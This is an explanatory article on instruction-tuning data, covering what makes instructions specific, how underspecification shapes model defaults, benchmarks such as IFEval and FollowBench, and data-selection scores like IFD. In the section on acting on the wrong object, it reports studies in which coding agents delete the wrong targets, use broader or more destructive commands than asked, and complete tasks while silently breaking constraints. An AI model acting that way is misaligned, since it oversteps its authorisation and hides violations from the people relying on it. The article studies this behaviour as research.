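# Instruction-tuning datasets: what makes an instruction specific enough to steer a model reliably

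## What an instruction-tuning example teaches and what "specific" means

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next piece of text over a huge collection of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but that does not make it useful to someone with a request, since a plausible continuation of a question on a web page is often another question. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on a dataset of instructions, each paired with a response they want the model to give. This stage is also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because people or other models supply the desired responses in advance.

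NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* covers datasets that vary widely in size and origin. Natural Instructions holds 193,000 examples from 61 existing language tasks. Alpaca holds 52,000 that an OpenAI model generated for less than $500, and Dolly holds 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. LIMA has only 1,000 carefully curated training examples, yet training on them worked better than training on Alpaca, so size matters less than one might expect. The overview lists what makes a good instruction as an open question. A large part of the answer is how much the instruction narrows down the response.

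### The parts of an example

An example can have up to three parts, which are an instruction, an input that the instruction applies to, and a response. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a set of small classification tasks whose items have all three. In one task, the instruction is "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise", the input is "The worm is in the meadow", and the response is X. Many examples have no separate input because the instruction, such as "Write a blog on French cuisine", doesn't need one.

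Tamkin and colleagues also made a version of each instruction with the category blanked out. In the worm example, X is still the correct response, but the sentence mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The same input and response now fit two rules equally well, so the example no longer teaches which one to follow. People who saw a blanked instruction and two labelled sentences scored about 50%, the same as guessing, except on a task about negation. With the full instruction, they were nearly perfect.

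### The training objective

During instruction tuning, an optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters so that each response in the dataset becomes more probable, given the instruction and input that precede it. Formally, it minimises the following loss, averaged over the examples:

$$-\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}, \text{input})$$

*Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same objective but splits the instruction in two. The loss is $-\log P(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the task, $c$ is the stated requirements on the response (papers usually call these constraints) and $y$ is the response.

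A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. If the model gives the X in the worm example a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. The loss falls to 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and to zero at a probability of 1.

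The formula has no term for whether the response obeys the instruction. If someone pairs "Answer in under 50 words" with a 200-word answer, training makes 200-word answers more probable after that instruction, just as a correct example would make short answers more probable.

### "Summarise this": a worked case

Suppose a dataset contains many examples whose instruction is just "Summarise this", followed by an article. The response is a single paragraph in 70% of them and a bulleted list in 30%, perhaps because two annotators had different habits. Nothing in the articles predicts which format the response uses.

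Write $q$ for the probability that the model gives to a paragraph. Its average loss on the choice of format is

$$-0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.88 bits. At $q = 0.5$ the loss is 1 bit. At $q = 0.9$ it is higher still, at 1.10 bits, because the model gives a probability of 0.1 to something that happens 30% of the time. If the model gave paragraphs a probability of 1, the loss would be infinite.

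So the objective teaches the model the 70/30 split itself, not that paragraphs are right or that the user may like either. The same goes for length, tone and whether responses open with "Sure, here it is". A real model only approximates this target, and it will carry the proportions over to instructions that resemble "Summarise this". A model's default is what it does about a requirement that the instruction leaves out, and here the default is a mixture that nobody designed.

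The output also depends on the decoder, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. A decoder that samples at random will produce bullets about three times in ten. One that always takes the most likely output will never produce them, because 0.3 is less than 0.7, so the bulleted 30% of the dataset has no visible effect. The temperature setting moves the decoder between these behaviours. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 70/30 into roughly 84/16. At zero, the decoder always picks the most likely output.

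(There is a wrinkle. The calculation treats the format as a single choice, whereas real decoders choose token by token. A paragraph can open with any of hundreds of words. If none of them has a probability above 0.3, the bullet mark is the likeliest first token, and a decoder that always takes the likeliest token would give bullets every time, although they are the minority. Either way the mixture collapses into one format, and the person who typed "Summarise this" had no say in which.)

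If the responses stay the same but each instruction becomes "Summarise this in one paragraph" or "Summarise this in bullet points", whichever matches its response, the uncertainty about the format given the instruction drops from 0.88 bits to zero. The best value of $q$ is then 1 after one instruction and 0 after the other, so even greedy decoding produces bullets for people who request them.

Information theory has a name for what the new instructions add: the conditional mutual information between instruction and response, given the input. In plain words, it is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the response, on average, for someone who has already seen the input. With $I$ for the instruction, $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the response and $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

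$$I(I;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid I, X)$$

When every instruction reads "Summarise this", the instruction gives no information about the format. Naming the format in every instruction adds an average of 0.88 bits per example, and naming it in a random half of them would add 0.44. These figures measure what the instruction adds given the input. If the annotators had used bullets for long articles and paragraphs for short ones, the article alone would determine the format, and naming it would add no information. The model could then learn a rule about article length that nobody had chosen.

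In *Task-Specificity Score*, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) build on this quantity to judge real datasets. Their score compares how likely a response is under its own instruction with how likely it is under plausible alternatives. They find that many examples are only weakly specified. For instance, a factual answer may be equally right for "answer the question" and "summarize the passage".

Still, information is not the same as usefulness. The 0.88 bits are worth having only if somebody cares about the format.

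### Specific, clear, long, complex, difficult

An instruction is specific if it rules out most of the responses its writer would reject. Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *PROMPT2BOX*. They count an instruction's implicit and explicit constraints, reasoning that each non-redundant one shrinks the set of valid responses. "Writing a romantic adventure story" is therefore more specific than "writing a romantic story". The two definitions agree for most purposes.

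An instruction can exclude nearly every possible text and still allow one the writer doesn't want. For example, "Summarise this medical record in four sentences, in lower case, without commas" allows a summary that gives the patient's name, which may be the one thing the writer needed to keep out. Defining specificity by the writer's purpose handles such cases, but it means nobody can tell how specific an instruction is from its wording alone.

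The literature uses the term more loosely. Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, uses "specificity" to mean how detailed or vague a prompt is, and other writers conflate specificity with four other properties that are worth distinguishing when building a dataset.

An instruction is clear if readers will understand it in the same way. "Write something about bees" is clear but hardly specific. "List the three largest customers by growth, as JSON with the keys name and growth" excludes almost every possible response, but it is unclear because it could mean the three fastest-growing customers or the three biggest ones sorted by growth.

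A short instruction can be more specific than a long one. "Summarise in one sentence, under 20 words" is more specific than "I would be very grateful if you could take the time to read the following text and then, using all your skill as a writer, put together the best and most helpful summary you can." Length is still the usual stand-in for specificity, because it is the easiest property to measure. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) separated the two in an experiment, though with image captions rather than instructions. They took captions for 5,000 photographs and had a model lengthen each one in two ways, by adding real details or by padding ("In the current situation, there are a total of three girls"). For each caption, they then ranked all 5,000 photographs by how well it fitted them. The right photograph came 12th on average for the detailed captions, 27th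 for the short originals and 34th for the padded ones. When captions were equally long, the study's 30 participants preferred the detailed ones. The same reasoning applies to instructions, with responses in place of photographs.

In this literature, complexity usually means the number of requirements an instruction states. "Write a story with a dragon, a storm, a lost letter, a moral and a happy ending" has five, but it doesn't specify the length, the tone or the reader's age. "Is this invoice overdue? Answer yes or no" has one requirement and allows only two outputs.

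Specificity also differs from difficulty. "Write the word blue and nothing else" is extremely specific but trivial, while "Write a joke that will make everyone laugh" is vague and very hard. Still, more specific instructions tend to be harder, since added constraints leave fewer acceptable responses. Bhuiya and colleagues rely on this tendency to test their measure of specificity, assuming that the quality scores of models' responses fall as prompts become more specific. Their measure tracked those scores better than prompt length did, with 45% less error on one collection of prompts and 18% less on another. This is decent evidence that length is an imperfect proxy for specificity, but weaker evidence that the new measure captures specificity rather than some other source of difficulty.

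### Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

An instruction can fail to be specific by being ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous instruction has more than one reading. "Write to the customers with questions" may mean sending questions to the customers, or writing to the customers who have questions. An underspecified instruction omits a requirement that matters, so responses that differ on that point all satisfy it. "Write to the customers about the delay" has one reading, but it leaves open whether to offer a refund. The writer can fix an ambiguous instruction by rewording it, and an underspecified one by adding the missing requirement.

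Linguists distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in much the same way. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" as an ambiguous sentence, since the telescope may be Andrei's or may be in the bag. "Don't spend too much" is only underspecified, because it leaves out what the listener should avoid spending. The paper also counts every ambiguous sentence as underspecified in a broad sense, because further information would settle its meaning. That broad sense is reasonable in linguistics, but the narrower one, which excludes ambiguity, is more useful for someone repairing a dataset.

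*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. In the paper's example, a developer writes a detailed prompt for a travel adviser, covering its task, tone and refusal to handle bookings. The prompt doesn't mention visa requirements or bad weather, so a traveller could end up at a border without the right papers.

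The word "essential" matters in that definition because every instruction leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. For example, "Summarise this" is adequate if any readable summary will do, but underspecified if the writer plans to paste the result onto a slide.

Tamkin and colleagues count their blanked instructions as task ambiguity, but in the terms used here those instructions are underspecified, because the category is missing and no word has two readings. Tamkin and colleagues also set aside ambiguous inputs. If the instruction is to work out whose phone it is and the input is "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", rewriting the instruction would not help, because the ambiguity is in the input.

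### Steering reliably, and two benchmarks that score it

Steering a model reliably requires both compliance and stability. Compliance means that the response meets the requirements stated in the instruction. Stability means that the model's behaviour stays the same when the wording changes but the request does not. A model can be stable without complying, for example if it ignores every word limit, however people phrase it. It can also respect a limit under one phrasing and exceed it under another. Researchers call the variation in a model's score across such rewordings its instruction sensitivity.

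Most published scores measure compliance, and the most common ones come from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It consists of 541 prompts with verifiable requirements, meaning ones that a short program can check. The 25 types of requirement include word counts, required or forbidden keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and the avoidance of commas. To make the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen requirements to a basic task, used a model to filter out illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the results by hand.

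IFEval measures two kinds of accuracy, each in a strict and a loose form. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every requirement. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual requirements met, which the paper calls instructions. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail a response over formatting alone. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if it puts the sentence in bold, because the formatting marks break the match. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response and counts a requirement as met if any version passes. The eight versions are the original and every combination of three edits, which are removing the asterisks used for formatting, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. Loose scoring can pass responses that should fail, since deleting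 a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. In late 2023, GPT-4 met all the requirements in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

A high score shows little more than that a model follows checkable requirements. In one sample prompt, the model is told to say who built the first artificial ice rink, include a name, a location and a year, and use fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass.

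IFEval has also become easy for strong models. Researchers increasingly add IFBench, a harder successor with 58 types of requirement, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) does. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes IFEval harder by testing stability. It adds nine close variants of each of the 541 prompts and counts a success only when a model passes all ten versions. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, passed 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the sets of ten. Only part of that drop is instability in the sense above, because just three of the nine variants are pure rewordings. The others add a harmless extra requirement or change a detail such as the word count. On the originals and their rewordings alone, GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the sets. Compliance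 and stability still seem to be different abilities, since Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on the sets of ten.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements that no simple program can check. Its 820 instructions come in series that add one constraint at a time, from level 1 to level 5. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes "Recommend me 5 Chinese films" at level 1, and level 2 restricts the choice to films released before 1990. The constraints concern content, situation, style, format or examples, and some series mix several kinds. In the series about examples, higher levels add misleading examples to the prompt instead of new requirements.

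Programs score the closed-ended items, and a strong language model judges the open-ended ones. The model is given the whole series, which shows the constraint added at each level. In a check on 100 cases, its judgments matched the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% without the series. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint, and the soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met. A response that meets two of three constraints therefore counts as zero toward the hard rate and two thirds toward the soft rate. Jiang and colleagues also report how many levels in a row a model clears, starting from level 1. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 3.3 levels.

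## What models do when an instruction leaves something out

IFEval and FollowBench score a model on the requirements stated in its prompt. Users also care about many things they never mention, and the model has to handle those too. If a user asks for a summary without giving a length, the model has to choose one. If someone tells an agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) to delete "the old branch", the agent has to pick a branch, ask which one, or do nothing.

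When an instruction leaves something out, the model may follow a default that the user would have rejected, or choose one reading of the request without mentioning the others. An agent may act on the wrong object. Nearly all the experiments on these failures vary the prompts given to finished models, not the training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of incomplete instructions in a dataset.

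### Following a default

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model's defaults match what people want. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from published prompts. GPT-4o proposed others, and human annotators picked out the important ones. Each prompt included 10 of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Scripts and a language model checked the responses against all 20. The language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

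The researchers ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt omitted it, and 93.1% lower in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Many omissions are therefore harmless, but a prompt writer can't tell which ones from the prompt alone.

The kind of requirement partly indicates whether a model will meet it when the instruction leaves it out. Models reached the 98% mark in 70.7% of cases when the unstated requirement concerned format, such as avoiding special characters. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs, such as warning a traveller about weather that could rule out an activity during their dates. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have already trained common formatting habits into the models,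 whereas corner cases are hard to predict. The figure for conditional requirements may even overstate the models' performance, because the checkers counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply.

Developers' prompts seem to focus on the wrong requirements. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when the test prompt left them out. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole collection. The published travel prompt leaves out visas but asks for clear and engaging answers, which a chatbot would probably attempt anyway.

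Even a default that suits the user is a shaky thing to rely on. Accuracy on an unstated requirement varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. It also changed when companies updated their models. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, and found drops of more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for instance, easily skimmable outputs became 48% less likely. A developer who had never asked for them would have had no warning. (Stating everything is not a full cure, since models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows.)

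Sometimes a single sentence is enough to replace a default. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave two models reference material that covered only part of each question. The default prompt did not tell them to stay within the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut these rates to zero for Claude and 6% for Llama, but Llama then withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material covered.

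So both models could leave out the extra claims, but did not do so by default. Whether that default was wrong depends on the user. The extra claims would have helped someone who wanted whatever the model could add about the subject, but not someone summarizing a contract.

### Choosing a reading without saying so

An attentive reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out, the wording doesn't reveal missing information. The user often doesn't know what the model lacks, and the model can fill in a likely value and answer confidently. In a long conversation, everything after that may depend on the assumption.

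Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how often this happens by giving five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in its original form and with its main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same.

When the detail was missing, the five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts, with little difference between models. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The cleanest comparison uses the 469 pairs in which the same model answered both versions of a question. The model got only the complete version right in 97 of these pairs and only the incomplete version right in 20.

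The answers gave readers little warning that a question was incomplete. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) named the person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These numbers probably depend heavily on the set-up. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which does little to encourage clarifying questions, and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. The shortened questions also varied in how much information they retained. Nearly half the guesses were right, so the remaining words must often have been enough. A scoring scheme that recognises only right and wrong answers will also penalise a model for asking. The two raters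 agreed closely with each other, but they had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies.

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers, also often proceed without acknowledging that a query is incomplete. This was the most common response for every agent in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026). Agents that did acknowledge the gap usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Stating the assumption did not reliably improve the answer, though it gives the reader something to correct.

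A model's unstated choices are easier to measure in programming, because programs can be run on the same inputs and their outputs compared. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, had three models write programs for the same task ten times. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number, which the task description didn't mention.

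Richter and Papadakis tested models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, using the original descriptions and deliberately flawed versions. They counted the tasks on which all ten of a model's programs behaved alike and failed. Across the three models, this happened on 10% to 16% of the original tasks and 23% to 55% of the flawed ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 11.1% on the originals to 23.0% on ambiguous descriptions and 32.3% on incomplete ones. It reached 49.7% on contradictory descriptions, although contradiction is a different fault from leaving something out.

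These figures may understate how well the models did. The tests are based on the original description, which the models never saw, so a program that fails may still be a reasonable reading of the flawed one. The more worrying result for users is that ten attempts gave no sign that the description could be read in more than one way.

Sampling several responses and looking for disagreement can miss many vague instructions. Flawed descriptions did increase disagreement on average, but on half to nearly three quarters of the flawed MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the flaw, all ten programs behaved alike. We would expect this if training had made one reading much more likely than the rest. If a model gives the alternative a probability of 1%, ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

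Worked examples in the prompt seem to help when a description is flawed. Problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, come with sample inputs and the correct outputs, and flaws in the descriptions barely changed how often the models settled on one wrong reading.

### Acting on the wrong object

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that maintain software systems. Its benchmark covers 69 kinds of routine job, such as deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. For each job, the researchers kept the environment and the correct action fixed and wrote 32 versions of the instruction. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the action affects a contained test system or a shared one where mistakes spread. Five pairings of a model with agent software worked through all 2,208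 prompts, with no human approving their commands.

A program compared each system before and after the run to check for two kinds of error. For example, someone might want an agent to delete one abandoned branch. If the agent deletes a colleague's branch instead, it has hit the wrong target. If it deletes the right branch with a command that is broader or more destructive than necessary, it has exceeded its scope. One run can involve both errors.

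Agents made at least one of these errors in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the pairing. Counting only the runs in which the agent acted at all, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, which makes the agents look worse than they were.)

Vague targets increased errors the most. When the instruction named a unique object, agents hit the wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that matched several objects, such as "the old one", they did so in 75.1%. Making the intended action less clear had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%. Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0%) as on contained ones (65.5%), so the possible damage made little difference to whether they acted.

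Even when an instruction uniquely named its target, agents exceeded the instruction's scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted on it. So an instruction may need to limit the action as well as name the target.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the model and the software it runs in, as well as the instruction. With the same agent software, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own software but in 10.5% inside another product, where it more often stopped after producing a plan. A default that looks like a result of training can therefore come partly from the software around the model.

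*AM-Bench* (2026) separates the effects of leaving out the goal, a constraint or the background. Missing or ambiguous goals cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear background mainly increased token use, adding an average of 66,600 tokens per task without improving success. When constraints were missing or ambiguous, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. This is the riskiest case for users, because they get a finished task with no sign that the agent broke a rule.

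How a detail goes missing also matters. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes details from complete tasks for office agents by deleting them, making them vague or replacing them with a generic phrase. In one task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, and centre all values horizontally. The table shows this task's wording after each kind of removal and Gemini 3 Flash's results on all the altered tasks.

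| Method | Header colour | Alignment of values | Altered tasks solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | no colour given | "in their cells" | 29.6% |
| Vague wording | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" | 19.2% |
| Generic phrase | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" | 27.5% |

Vague wording did worst, even though in this example it preserves more information than deletion does. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent assumes a phrase like "the file" refers to a specific file and picks one, whereas a missing detail is easier to notice. This guess is plausible, but the comparison used one model and variants of only 13 original tasks.

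Of the 233 tasks with deleted details, the agent failed every attempt at 146, got mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out what was missing on 15. The deletions turned the remaining 18 into different but sensible tasks, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". The shorter request is complete as written, so no agent could tell that an age range had been removed, and a user who wants one has to state it.

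For their final benchmark, Pu and colleagues also let agents question a simulated user who knew the original task. On 100 altered tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. It had solved all the original tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve, and half the alterations had already made agents fail consistently, so the drop to 47% doesn't show how often ordinary omissions do harm. The recovery to 78% is better evidence that the missing details caused the failures.

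### When vaguer wording helped

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on programming prompts they had altered by deleting one constraint or by replacing precise terms and names with vaguer ones. Deleting a constraint lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval, whose problems have only a short description, and by 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

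Vaguer wording changed the results for many LiveCodeBench problems, even though the net loss was small. An average of 43.0 problems per model went from solved to unsolved, and 41.1 went from unsolved to solved.

One of the improved problems asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest path through the network. The original prompt included a limit of a billion units on the length of a road, and the model subtracted the longest single road instead. In the sample case, where the roads add up to 9, it got 18 − 4 = 14 when the answer was 18 − 7 = 11. After the researchers deleted the limit, the model used the correct method. They think the limit, together with a note about overflow, had triggered a shortcut the model had memorised from other problems. In other cases, replacing a familiar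 variable name or technical term seemed to break a similar association.

The explanation is believable, but it comes from reading prompts and programs, not from examining the models' internals. Chance could account for much of the pattern, since any rewording will make some borderline answers right and others wrong. Akli and colleagues found 69 problems that improved in at least two models when the wording became vaguer. If each model's improvements had fallen on random problems, the expected number would be about 58. Fifteen problems improved in at least three models, against about six expected by chance, so there may be a real effect on a few of them. When constraints were deleted, 27 problems improved in at least two models, slightly fewer than the 31 or so expected by chance.

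Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence against including details that rule out unwanted responses. The limit on road length describes the input, and removing it made no wrong route acceptable. Much of the vaguer wording also left the task unchanged, and LiveCodeBench's sample answers still showed what the program had to do. The narrower lesson is that extra words can mislead a model even when they are true, so each detail should be there to rule something out.

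### From prompts to training data

The prompt studies show that models have strong defaults, which must come largely from training, but they cannot separate the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and later stages. None of this evidence directly shows that vague instructions in a dataset cause off-target outputs later. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same responses, once with vague instructions and once with specific ones.

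The model updates in Yang and colleagues' study give slightly more direct evidence about the effect of training, because the prompts stayed the same while the models changed. Training evidently altered how the models handled unstated requirements. But a new version of GPT-4o may differ from the old one in many ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its instruction data caused the change. At most, the results suggest which instructions in a dataset to check first. Models are worst at guessing conditional requirements and the identity of the target, so an instruction that omits these is more likely to need repair than one that omits a common formatting preference.

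A few experiments vary the training text. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories after replacing pairs of unrelated words with an invented word that could mean either. As the number of ambiguous words grew, the models became worse at producing them, but overall accuracy did not fall. The study concerns single words and involves no instructions, so it provides very little evidence about instruction tuning.

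AmbiBench, an early controlled test by Tamkin and colleagues, compared instructions that named the relevant category with instructions that left it blank. The best models could only guess when the category was blank, much as people did. When it was named, two of OpenAI's largest models with human-feedback training came close to human accuracy. An equally large model without that training did poorly with equally complete instructions, so a specific instruction helps only if the model has learned to use it.

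Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned that weaker model on 272 training items. Each item was a series of labelled sentences in which two features varied, such as whether a sentence mentioned an animal and whether it mentioned an indoor place. Early in the series, either feature could explain the labels, and later sentences showed which one was correct. After this training, the model matched one of the two stronger models on kinds of category it had not seen in training. Fine-tuning on a control set, in which only one feature varied and so the rule was always clear, did not improve the model.

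In those 272 items, the model could work out the missing rule from the sentences in front of it, and training rewarded it for doing so. If the instruction is "Summarise this" and the response is a paragraph or a list according to the annotator's habit, the model has no way to infer which format is wanted. The result therefore doesn't justify vague instructions. One small experiment with simple categories cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that a dataset can safely leave out what the rest of the example supplies.

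## Measuring whether an instruction determines its response

A reader can see that "Summarise this" leaves the format open, but few people have time to read all 52,000 examples in Alpaca, so researchers have looked for scores that a program can compute for every example. Most of these scores come from a language model's probabilities. The program feeds the model an instruction, its input and the response already in the dataset, and records the probability the model gives each response token. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the response's log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a response with a log-likelihood of −12 is about 2.7 times as likely as one at −13.

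Three scores use this number. Perplexity measures how likely the response is. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the instruction helps to predict the response, and the Task-Specificity Score (TSS) measures whether the response would fit other instructions equally well.

### Perplexity: is the response likely?

For an instruction $I$, an input $X$ and a response $Y$ of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

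$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid I, X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log p(Y \mid I, X)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the response. A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 1/10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely choices. A ten-token response with a log-likelihood of −12 has a perplexity of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

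Some filters keep the responses with the lowest perplexity, on the theory that they are fluent and familiar, while others keep those with the highest, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. Neither choice is a good measure of the instruction, because a response like "Paris is the capital of France" has a low perplexity after almost any request about France.

Selecting the examples with the highest perplexity has worked badly. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used various methods to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 200,000, then tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. Models trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 40.9, compared with 39.4 for examples from the middle of the perplexity range and 34.2 for those from the top.

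### IFD: does the instruction help?

A response can have a high perplexity just because it contains rare words. To allow for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, divided the average loss per token on the response by the loss on the same response with nothing before it:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\log p(Y \mid I, X)}{-\frac{1}{N}\log p(Y)}$$

If the ten-token response has a log-likelihood of −12 after its instruction and −20 alone, its IFD is 0.6. A score of 1 or more means the instruction did not help, and Li and colleagues discarded such examples as mismatched. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) still uses that cut-off to clean training examples for Verilog, a language for designing chips.

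*Superfiltering*, by the same team, switched to a ratio of perplexities, and other researchers have followed. The two ratios agree on which examples score below 1, but they can rank those examples differently. Suppose one response has a loss of 1.2 with its instruction and 2.0 without it, and another has losses of 0.2 and 0.5. The first example has the higher loss ratio (0.6 against 0.4), but the second has the higher perplexity ratio (0.74 against 0.45).

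Among examples that score below 1, the filter keeps those with the highest scores, where the instruction helped least. The rationale is that the model has not yet learned to use these instructions and so has more to gain from them. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) instead interprets a high score as a sign that the instruction is "either ambiguous or unhelpful". Both interpretations can be true of different examples, and the score does not distinguish between the two cases.

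In the 2023 experiments, examples with high scores made better training data. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred the model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca 49 times and the model trained on all of it 26 times. Selecting the examples with the lowest scores produced the worst models of any method in the comparison. The most common requests in the lowest 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence, while those in the highest 5% were to write or generate a story.

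Examples like "Write a story", which leaves almost everything open, made a better chatbot than examples like "Correct the punctuation", which leaves very little open. This comparison is not a clean test of whether specific instructions are worse, partly because Li and colleagues removed the instruction and the input together. A corrected sentence repeats most of the original, so the input makes it predictable whatever the instruction is. Its low IFD therefore doesn't show that the instruction determined the response.

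Stories are also longer than corrected sentences, and the gains from IFD look partly like a preference for long answers. Ivison and colleagues' IFD selection scored 45.9 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended chat, against 18.4 for random choice. On SQuAD, where the answers are short phrases from a passage, it scored 57.9 against 83.5, and its average over all seven benchmarks was below random. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the 10% of the WizardLM dataset with the highest IFD. Both models beat their full-data counterparts on AlpacaEval's raw win rate, but both fell behind once the benchmark corrected for length. (On another dataset, Llama gained on both measures.)

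Length can distort other scores too. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures by splitting datasets into low, middle and high thirds and training a separate model on each. The best predictor of low perplexity on held-out examples was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt. A measure of how closely prompt and response matched in meaning also seemed to work on one dataset, Natural Instructions, where nearly half of the examples with the highest length ratios were also in the top third for matching. On a second dataset, FLAN, nearly half of the high-ratio examples were in the middle third for matching, and that third trained the best model. Removing the high-ratio examples eliminated the middle third's advantage. The study used a single random seed and did not test IFD or TSS, but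 it would still be sensible to compare examples of similar length when using those scores.

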